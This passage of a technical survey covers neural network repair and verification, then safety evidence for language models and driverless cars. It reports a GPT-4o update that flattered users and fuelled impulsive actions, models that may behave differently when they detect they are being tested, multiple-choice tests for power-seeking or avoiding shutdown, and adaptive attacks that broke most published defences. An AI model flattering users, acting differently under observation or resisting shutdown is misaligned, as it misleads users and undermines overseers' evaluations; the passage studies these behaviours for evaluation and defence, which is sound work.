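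The loop might never stop, though. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove that it stops for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the constraint is linear in the output, each input has a fixed range, and the verifier always returns the violation with the lowest margin. A linear model has its lowest margin at a corner of the input region. With five inputs the region has 32 corners, so the verifier can return at most 32 different violations before the loop ends. A single ReLU neuron is not linear, but increasing any one input either never raises its output or never lowers it. Each input can therefore be moved to an end of its range without raising the margin, which leads to a corner at least as bad as the starting point. The same argument then works if the verifier picks corners when there is a tie.

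In a network with hidden layers, the worst violation can be anywhere in the region, and it can move whenever the weights change. The loop can then chase it forever if the region is unbounded. Take a network with one adjustable weight $\theta$, whose input $x$ can be any real number. Its margin is

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(\theta - x) + \text{ReLU}(-\theta) - 1,$$

and it performs best when $\text{ReLU}(-\theta)$ is zero, which is true of every $\theta$ from 0 upwards. The loop can run like this:

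| Round | Weight $\theta$ | Violation found | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $x = 0$ | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | $x = 1$ | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | $x = 2$ | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | $x = 3$ | −1 |

Each new weight fixes every violation on the list, but some input further along always still violates the constraint. A weight of −1 would satisfy the constraint for every input. The loop never reaches that weight because some positive weight always fixes the listed violations without reducing performance.

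If $x$ were restricted to values between 0 and 10, the same sequence would end at $\theta = 11$. Real constraints, such as those for ACAS Xu, usually have bounded regions. For networks with bounded regions, Boetius, Leue and Sutter could neither prove nor disprove that the loop always ends.

They did show that the procedure can run forever, even for a linear model, if the verifier returns any violation instead of the worst one. Suppose the margin is $\theta - x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, and step 2 picks the smallest $\theta$ that fixes the violations found so far. The correct $\theta$ is 1, but if the verifier returns the violations 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, ..., which approach 1/2, $\theta$ will never exceed 1/2.

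This failure depends on step 2 correcting each listed violation only as much as necessary. If it raised the margin at each listed violation to at least 0.01, $\theta$ would grow by at least 0.01 per round and the loop would end within about 100 rounds. A similar argument works for networks if retraining always succeeds and the margin's Lipschitz constant never exceeds $L$. Each correction then removes all violations within a distance of $0.01/L$ of the corrected input, which limits the number of rounds. With many input variables, however, that limit is as impractically large as the number of tests needed to cover the region.

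In practice, the loop seems to end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter saw no endless runs in their experiments, which included 34 ACAS Xu repairs. Repair took fewer rounds in 79% of the ACAS Xu cases when the verifier returned the worst violation, but it finished sooner in 97% of them when the verifier stopped at the first violation.

They also corrected a digit classifier by using a gradient search first and calling the verifier only when the search found no more violations. The search was about ten times faster, but the verifier often found violations it had missed, so an engineer who relied on the search alone would have accepted a faulty network. Correcting the remaining violations took several more rounds.

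Sometimes no correction exists. Boetius, Leue and Sutter tested this on small linear models that predict where a record is stored in a database, with a limit on the prediction error. Because each model has only one input, checking both ends of its range is enough, and an exact method can find the best correction whenever there is one. With this method, 72% of the models met the stricter of two limits, so no choice of weights would have worked for the other 28%. Two methods based on the loop reached only 58% and 30%, so they failed on some models that could have been corrected.

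### Removed and introduced violations in an artificial ankle

In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) measured how many violations a correction removed and how many it introduced. Their network controls a powered ankle prosthesis. It predicts the angle the ankle should take from the angles and angular speeds of the wearer's upper and lower leg over the last ten sensor readings.

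Majd and colleagues' method changes the weights of a single layer. It uses the same exact encoding of ReLU neurons as verifiers, but treats that layer's weights as unknowns. A solver looks for weights that keep the prediction error low and satisfy the constraint at each of 150 chosen samples. The guarantee covers only those samples, so they tested the corrected network on 2,000 others. They used three constraints: an upper limit on the ankle angle, a limit on how much the angle can change from one reading to the next, and a zone of ankle angles the network must avoid when the thigh is in a certain position.

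The first number in each cell below is the share of violations that the correction removed, and the second is the share of test inputs that were safe before the correction and faulty after it. Both are averages over 50 runs. The last column is for REASSURE, a method that adds local patches to the network.

| Constraint | One-layer repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
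| Angle limit | 99% / 0.09% | 97% / 0.95% | 98% / 0.65% | 97% / 0% |
| Rate limit | 98% / 0.19% | 88% / 2.47% | 98% / 0.28% | 19% / 85% |
| Forbidden zone | 93% / 0.11% | 72% / 0.27% | 76% / 0.12% | No solution |

Majd and colleagues continued fine-tuning and retraining until the network obeyed the constraint on every repair-set input that had violated it. The 72% and 76% figures for the forbidden zone must therefore include other inputs, so success on the fitted inputs carried over only partly. Fine-tuning for the rate limit also caused new violations on about 49 of the 2,000 test inputs, compared with about four for the one-layer repair.

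This evidence is a narrower sample than its size suggests. The sensors took 100 readings per second, so 2,000 readings cover 20 seconds of one person walking, and neighbouring inputs share most of their readings. The $3/n$ rule and others like it assume independent tests, so they do not apply.

In a more demanding test, the same person, who has no amputation, walked for ten minutes with the prosthesis attached below the leg. Its weight and position changed the person's gait, producing strides unlike those in the training data. The corrected networks still kept to the angle and rate limits. Majd and colleagues did not test the forbidden zone this way. They describe a version of their method with a verifier in the loop, which would extend the guarantee to the whole region if the loop ended.

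### Patching one linear piece at a time

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, designed REASSURE to correct a whole neighbourhood of a violation without affecting the rest of the domain. It works on one region of the input domain at a time. Within each region, no neuron switches between active and inactive, so the network is linear.

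One of their examples has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2),$$

which must stay between 0 and 2. At the input (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Both neurons are active there, and on the whole piece where both are active, $y = 3x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Adding $1 - x_1 - x_2$ on this piece turns the output into $2x_1$, which always lies between 0 and 2. The patch removes every violation on the piece, including ones that nobody has found.

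A small extra network confines the patch to the piece. It outputs 1 on the piece and falls steeply to 0 outside it, like the narrow bump that can hide a violation from a finite test set. Fu and Li prove that if the fall is steep enough, the patch changes nothing on pieces that don't touch the patched one, and neighbouring pieces that obeyed the constraint before the patch still obey it afterwards.

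Fu and Li print a different patch for this example, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. It lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 1.7, which is allowed, but it also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is not allowed. This is probably a slip in the example, since the method checks every corner of the piece, including (0.2, 0.4). The printed patch still shows how easily a correction can fix the known violation and fail somewhere else.

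Fu and Li tested REASSURE on HorizontalCAS, an open-source system based on early ACAS Xu prototypes, whose training data are public. They required one network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. By listing all the linear pieces in the precondition region, they found 87 that broke the constraint. To look for side effects, they used the mirror-image constraint, under which an intruder from the right calls for a strong left turn, and checked 79 pieces that obeyed it before the correction. They compared REASSURE with PRDNN, an earlier method that also guarantees the repaired pieces but changes the network's behaviour more widely:

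| Pieces repaired | REASSURE: correct pieces broken | REASSURE: accuracy | PRDNN: correct pieces broken | PRDNN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 98.1% | 4% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 0% | 98.1% | 8% | 83.1% |
| 50 | 0% | 98.1% | 8% | 83.8% |
| 87 | 0% | 97.8% | 0% | 85.6% |

Accuracy before the correction was 97.9%. In the last row, PRDNN broke none of the 79 pieces but lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, so checking only the mirror-image constraint would have missed most of the damage. For REASSURE, the evidence is a proof on the 87 repaired pieces, a complete check of 79 others, and a sample of training data elsewhere, because there were no separate test data. REASSURE's 87 patches also average 66 new parameters each, adding about 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000.

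In another experiment, Fu and Li patched a digit classifier to correct images it had got wrong in its 10,000-image test set, then measured accuracy on the same set. Correcting 100 images would raise accuracy by one percentage point if nothing else changed, and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The results for 10, 20 and 50 images also match the gains expected from the corrected images alone. The patches did no visible harm, but they don't seem to have fixed other mistakes either. Fine-tuning on 50 images fixed those 50 but reduced accuracy to 67.0%.

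REASSURE probably did poorly on the prosthesis because Fu and Li's guarantees do not cover the rate limit or the forbidden zone. The guarantees are for constraints on the outputs alone, but the rate limit compares the output with the previous ankle angle, which is an input. The method also requires the permitted outputs to form a single connected range, and the forbidden zone splits the permitted angles into two.

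### Retraining on the exact unsafe region

In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) calculate all the inputs that break a constraint before they retrain the network. Their program splits the precondition region according to which neurons are active, as a branch-and-bound verifier does, then traces the unsafe outputs back to the inputs that produce them.

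The result is a set of pieces on which the network is linear and always unsafe. The worst violation on each piece is at a corner, so Yang and colleagues add the corners to the training data, labeling each with the nearest safe output. They retrain and repeat the calculation until no unsafe inputs remain and accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold.

Yang and colleagues trained 45 HorizontalCAS networks and checked each against three constraints. Eleven networks broke at least one. The method corrected all 11 in 2 to 14 rounds, which took between 8 seconds and 18 minutes per network. The corrected networks are proven to satisfy all three constraints over the full precondition regions, so fixing one constraint did not break another. Yang and colleagues think the regions may be too far apart for a correction in one to affect the others, so the result gives little evidence about constraints on neighbouring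 regions.

Accuracy rose in 10 of the 11 networks, with changes ranging from −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points. Like property 2, all three constraints only forbid "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, so accuracy cannot measure the violations or their removal. The gains may come entirely from longer training. A comparison with networks given the same extra training without the added corners would have shown whether they do.

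Exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so repair methods for them often rely on samples. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate which neurons contribute most to a fault, such as a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier choose a particular class, and then adjust those neurons using an evolutionary search. They count a repair as successful if the fault rate on a test set falls to a chosen threshold and accuracy does not drop too far, so a network can count as repaired even if it still has violations in the test set.

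### Correcting a controller before the failure

In a closed loop, the output that needs correcting may come several steps before the accident. Kresse and colleagues designed their method, ReachECO, for controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. It works as follows:

1. Start from a set of initial states and calculate, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could reach.
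2. If the region touches an unsafe state, look for another action at the step before that would avoid it.
3. If no action does, go back one more step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repeat this as far back as necessary.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the requirements found so far hold together, and stay close to the original controller.
5. Recalculate the reachable region from the first step that the changes affect, and continue.

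Unlike the retraining loop, this procedure always ends under fairly mild assumptions, because there are finitely many cells and actions. It returns either a controller with a proof of safety or "unknown". If the reachable region stops growing, the proof holds for unlimited time.

Kresse and colleagues tested the correction program on five cruise controllers that must not hit a car ahead driving at constant speed. When they specified which states make a crash unavoidable, the program proved all five corrected controllers safe and changed the action in 8.2% of the cells on average. When they specified only what a crash is, it changed the action in 12.6%. Fine-tuning the same controllers until a verifier accepted them also produced proofs, but it changed the action in 96.9%. A corrected controller can therefore be proved safe even when the correction has replaced almost all of its original behaviour.

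In another test, a controller steered a car past obstacles in 1,000 simulated drives without an unsafe moment. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 0.3% of drives could still be unsafe. An attempt to prove the controller safe failed because the calculated region reached an unsafe state after three steps. After ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, the proof succeeded. The calculated region is larger than the true one, so Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault that the simulations missed or had been safe all along.

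The proofs depend on the vehicle's equations of motion and on the chosen initial states. Cells that the vehicle cannot reach from those states keep their original actions, which could be unsafe if the vehicle started there. The tested systems also had few variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

### Testing every point on a grid

Christensen and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, avoid untested inputs with the grid design described earlier, which they call Safety Nets. They applied it to HorizontalCAS and to VerticalCAS, a companion system that advises pilots to climb or descend:

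| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |

Each network is trained on every grid point and tested on the same points. The networks receive no other inputs, so it doesn't matter that testing on training data usually reveals little about new ones. In the best designs, the networks give the right advisory for at least 97% of the points. The system has to store the advisories for the remaining points in a table, which for a HorizontalCAS network means at most about 1,600 points.

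This correction cannot have side effects on the grid, because it changes the advisory only at points where the network was wrong. It also works for an inaccurate network, which needs a larger correction table, and therefore more memory, to give the same advisories. The finished HorizontalCAS system is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table.

Between grid points, the guarantee depends on rounding the input to the nearest one. The pilot gets the original table's advisory for that point, which may not suit the aircraft's actual position. The HorizontalCAS grid has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 50,000 feet away, that moves its position sideways by nearly 4,000 feet.

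If the system instead passed unrounded measurements to the network, the test would not guarantee the network's behavior between the tested points, and the stored advisories would apply only at the exact points they were stored for.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of Safety Nets that covered the gaps. Its designers divided the continuous inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether every advisory the network could give within each box was consistent with the table. They stored the table's entries for every box where the proof failed. This gave a stronger guarantee, but they did it for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

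Both versions keep any faults in the original table, and neither shows that a whole encounter ends safely. Bak and Tran's backward method could help verify the closed loop, since it also works on rounded inputs.

### What an evaluation of a correction should report

A correction can introduce new violations even when the total number falls. Suppose a network breaks a constraint at 100 of 10,000 fresh test inputs before a correction and at 40 of them afterwards. The correction may have removed 60 violations and added none, or removed all 100 and added 40 at other inputs. Comparing the two networks on each input distinguishes these cases, so an evaluation should report removed and introduced violations separately.

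The count of removed violations should exclude the inputs used to fit the correction, because nearly every method succeeds on those. The count of introduced violations should cover constraints that the network obeyed before the correction, tested on points drawn from each constraint's precondition region. If none of 10,000 independent points shows a new violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of new violations is 0.03%.

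Measuring a corrected network's accuracy requires labels from a source other than the original network, such as the lookup table. Majd and colleagues compared the prosthesis network's new ankle angles with its old ones and found average differences of 0.35 to 1.4 degrees for their method. These figures measure how much the angles changed, but not whether the new ones were better for walking.

Finally, the evaluation should state whether each constraint is proved, violated or undecided over its whole region. For a controller, it should also state whether that verdict covers single outputs or entire runs, and from which starting states. Engineers have to obtain these verdicts again after every correction, and a correction can make that harder. Kresse and colleagues used REASSURE to patch one cruise controller, and the patch changed only 1.2% of the controller's behaviour. Their verifier could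 not process networks patched this way, so the verdict on the corrected controller remained undecided.

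## Language models and driverless cars: evidence without proof

An undecided verdict is normal for a chatbot or a driverless car. Their networks are far larger than those of ACAS Xu, and many of the rules people care about, such as "do not help anyone make a weapon", have no exact mathematical form. Evidence about their safety comes from samples of behaviour, searches for failures and experience in use.

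### Transformers and proof

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words). At many points in the calculation, the network gives each token a score $s_i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information from the tokens. The weights come from the *softmax* function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

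Simple range calculations give poor limits here. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score between 0 and 1. The numerator is at most 2.72 and the denominator is at least 2, so the calculated upper limit on a weight is 1.36, which is useless because no weight can exceed 1. The true maximum is 0.73, reached when one score is 1 and the other is 0.

A verifier can find the exact maximum of a weighted average of fixed values. Raising a token's score raises the average if the token's value is above the average, and lowers it if the value is below. So at the maximum, the tokens with the highest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. With 1,000 tokens, the verifier has to try only about 1,000 combinations of scores instead of $2^{1000}$. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact optimisation of the softmax to tighten transformer verification.

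Size is still a barrier to verification. The best verifier in the 2025 competition already had trouble with small image transformers, and large language models have many thousands of times as many weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a different approach using automata, simple abstract machines that mathematicians understand well. Relating a transformer to such a machine could show what the transformer's design can and cannot do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues guaranteed limits on the probability of unsafe behaviour. There is still no known proof that a full-size chatbot obeys a rule about the meaning of its answers.

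### What counts as a violation

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Its input domain can't be covered with balls around passed tests, as the domain of a smooth network with five inputs could be, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

The condition on the output is also harder to check. A program can compare five advisory scores exactly, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and judges make mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a violation, and a judge catches every violation but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, the judge will flag about 110, of which only ten are violations. People can remove the false alarms by rereading the flagged answers. But if the judge also misses some violations, those will go undetected among the about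 99,890 answers that nobody rereads.

Finally, the same prompt can produce different answers, because a language model usually generates text by drawing each token at random, using probabilities that the network calculates. Each prompt $x$ therefore has its own violation probability, $p(x)$. The token probabilities come from a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so in principle the model could produce any text, including forbidden text. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing, no such model can satisfy a rule that violations must be impossible, so a usable rule has to set a limit on $p(x)$.

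An average over prompts can hide large differences in $p(x)$. One model might always fail on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while another might fail on every prompt with probability 1 in 1,000. A test that draws one answer per prompt would give both models the same expected failure rate, but drawing many answers per prompt would tell them apart. The difference matters because anyone who finds a bad prompt for the first model can make it fail every time.

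### Forecasting the worst prompt

By the $3/n$ rule, 1,000 independent answers without a violation leave room for a violation rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 violations in a million answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more out of a small test by measuring $p(x)$ even for prompts that have not yet produced a violation. They then estimate how high the probability will climb as the number of prompts grows:

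1. Estimate $p$ for each prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of $S$, the share of prompts that score higher: $\ln S = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores.
4. For $n$ prompts, find the score that the line predicts for the top $1/n$ of prompts:
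$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$
5. Convert the score back to a probability, $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

(The paper prints $\ln n - b$ in the fourth step, which looks like a sign error because it doesn't follow from the line before it.)

The straight line is an assumption from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

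The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that the top 1% have a violation probability of at least one in a million, and that the single worst prompt has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

| Number of prompts | Violation probability of the worst prompt |
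|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no violation. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a violation about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. In most of these experiments, they picked one harmful text and calculated its exact probability from the token probabilities. This calculation takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

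The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last column gives the errors for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
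| Chance of at least one violation overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, and the average absolute difference between forecast and true value was below two percentage points. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

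The chance of at least one violation can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one is 39%.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Their predictions of the worst prompt's probability of producing that information were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether this probability would exceed one half.

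Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour without an attacker, using 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model for a particular application. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad option more likely than the alternative, the average forecast error for the worst prompt was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

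The forecasts can also guide a search. A tester with a fixed budget might have to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better in 63% of 223 cases, only slightly better than the 54% a tester would get by always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

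All of these forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line holds that far out. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

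Even without such changes, the top ten scores might not reflect the real danger. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always causes a violation, and $p(x)$ is negligible for all other prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase, and the fitted line would then describe only the harmless prompts. The phrase has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million prompts in use.

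### Estimating the probability of a rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of estimating how often a small transformer would rank one particular token first when the prompts come from a known random distribution. For very rare tokens, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

One of their approaches was *importance sampling*, which oversamples prompts likely to produce the token and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose the token appears whenever, and only when, a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. If half of the sampled prompts contain the word, half will produce the token. Each hit counts as 0.000002, the word's true frequency divided by its frequency in the sample. The average over even a handful of sampled prompts is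 then close to one in a million, the token's true probability.

Another approach splits the network's internal activity for each prompt into two parts and combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another, so 1,000 prompts give a million combinations. Some of these may produce the rare token even if none of the 1,000 prompts did.

Importance sampling worked better than the methods based on internal activity. In two sets of results, its average losses were between 2.2 and 3.3, where a lower loss means a more accurate estimate. The best activity-based method had losses of 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess had 6.5 and 6.9.

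*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often fails to find any prompt that produces the token, so its estimate is zero. It also requires the exact probability of each prompt, which is unavailable for messages that people write. Recombining the internal activity is accurate only if the two parts are independent. In practice they are only uncorrelated, and the method tends to overestimate rare events.

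The 2026 paper instead relies on the idea behind multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on smaller networks. It also proposes new rules for grading estimates. Ordinary squared error penalizes an estimate of zero by only $10^{-12}$ when the true probability is one in a million, even though the estimate misses the risk entirely. The new rules cover probabilities of very different sizes, and an estimator gets the best expected grade by giving the true probability.

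### Auditing by other models

Forecasts and rare-event estimates need a source of prompts. An automated audit uses a language model to invent them, and to change its approach as the conversation develops. Petri, an open-source tool that Kai Fronsdal, Isha Gupta and colleagues at Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models:

1. A researcher describes a kind of bad behaviour to look for, such as deceiving the user.
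2. An *auditor* model makes up a situation and holds a conversation of several turns with the *target*, the model under test. If the target tries to use a tool, such as an email program, the auditor makes up the result.
3. A *judge* model reads the whole conversation and scores it.

Bloom, a companion tool from later in 2025, examines one behaviour in more depth.

An audit resembles the fuzzing of smaller networks, except that an auditor, rather than random mutation, produces the test inputs. As with fuzzing, the share of tests that fail is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

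Invented situations can also be unrealistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains that auditors have to build a plausible environment from nothing, which can lead to contradictions and to clues that the conversation is a test. If the target behaves differently when such clues are present, a clean audit says little about its behaviour elsewhere. Several tools from 2026 try to reduce the problem:

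| Tool | Change |
|---|---|
| Gram | The auditor observes the target instead of trying to provoke it |
| LURE | Replays a real working session and adds one test request at the end |
| Continuation audits | Start from a real, harmless programming session and let the auditor take over |

A real session makes the test more realistic but limits it to situations similar to ones that have already occurred.

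An audit can also make a model look safer than it is if the auditor is unable or unwilling to elicit harmful behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will help a malicious user cause serious harm, reports that existing auditor models either refuse to play that user or fail to get the target to do harmful work. Auditors, like searches for hidden counterexamples, can be tested on models with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with models that have hidden behaviours, so researchers can count how many an auditing method misses.

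A language model that almost never fails on fixed prompts can still have violations that a skilled and determined attacker finds easily. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences for language models, some of which rely on additional safety training. Most of the original evaluations had reported failure rates near zero, typically against fixed prompts or a weak search. When the researchers adapted their search to each defence, the failure rate rose above 90% for most of them. These rates apply to skilled and determined attackers, so they do not predict how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

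### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Someone also has to decide what a search should look for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

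OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had checked before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trials with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Tests specifically for sycophancy | None in the release process |

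The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured whether the model followed them. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the experts' misgivings, and later called this the wrong decision.

Testing with more users might not have helped, because the trials relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. People may well prefer an answer that flatters them, so a violation could improve the score. The ACAS Xu test set had a similar defect, since its labels came from the faulty network.

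The same kind of feedback probably contributed to the fault. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own. Corrections that appear harmless when tested separately may therefore still do harm in combination.

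OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the model's behaviour in use had shown the company that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measured results look good.

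This is the developer's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the model flattered users before or after the update. It does show that the model broke a behavioural rule while receiving good average ratings. This fault was common enough for people to notice within days, but rarer faults may not be found as quickly.

### School buses and Waymo's software fix

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals turn off. This requirement is much closer to a formal safety constraint than "do not flatter" is. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke the rule in the autumn of 2025.

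Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driving software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking vehicles with priority, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problems until a software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system sometimes concluded that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing.

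The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| September 22 | First known event of this kind |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| November 20 | The Austin school district reports 19 violations since the school year began |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
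| January 12, 2026 | Another car passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Some of the first failures reported after the fix may have involved cars that still had the old software. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after November 5, when Waymo wrote to say that software updates were in place. But the installation took until November 17. The recall report lists 12 citations related to the fault, the last on November 14.

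Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said in December it believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News. Five more violations in eight weeks is a lower rate than the earlier 1.5 per week, but about three of those weeks were school holidays. At the old rate, the other five weeks would have produced seven or eight violations on average, with a 24% chance of five or fewer. Violations therefore continued in Austin, but the counts are too small to show whether the fix reduced them.

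NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore didn't end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the following year, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%.

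The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential and that an inquiry of this kind is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

The January 12 incident had at least one cause outside the software. According to a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A proof that the driving network always stops for a bus it recognises would not have covered this case,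 because the wrong information came from a person.

A driving system consists of sensors, several networks, ordinary software and remote staff. The autumn violations arose when a change to how the system predicts other road users triggered an older feature in another part. The recall fix stopped the system from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident.

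### A low crash rate and a broken rule

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. Three is a small number, but even at the 95% upper bound of about eight crashes, the reduction would be more than 85%.

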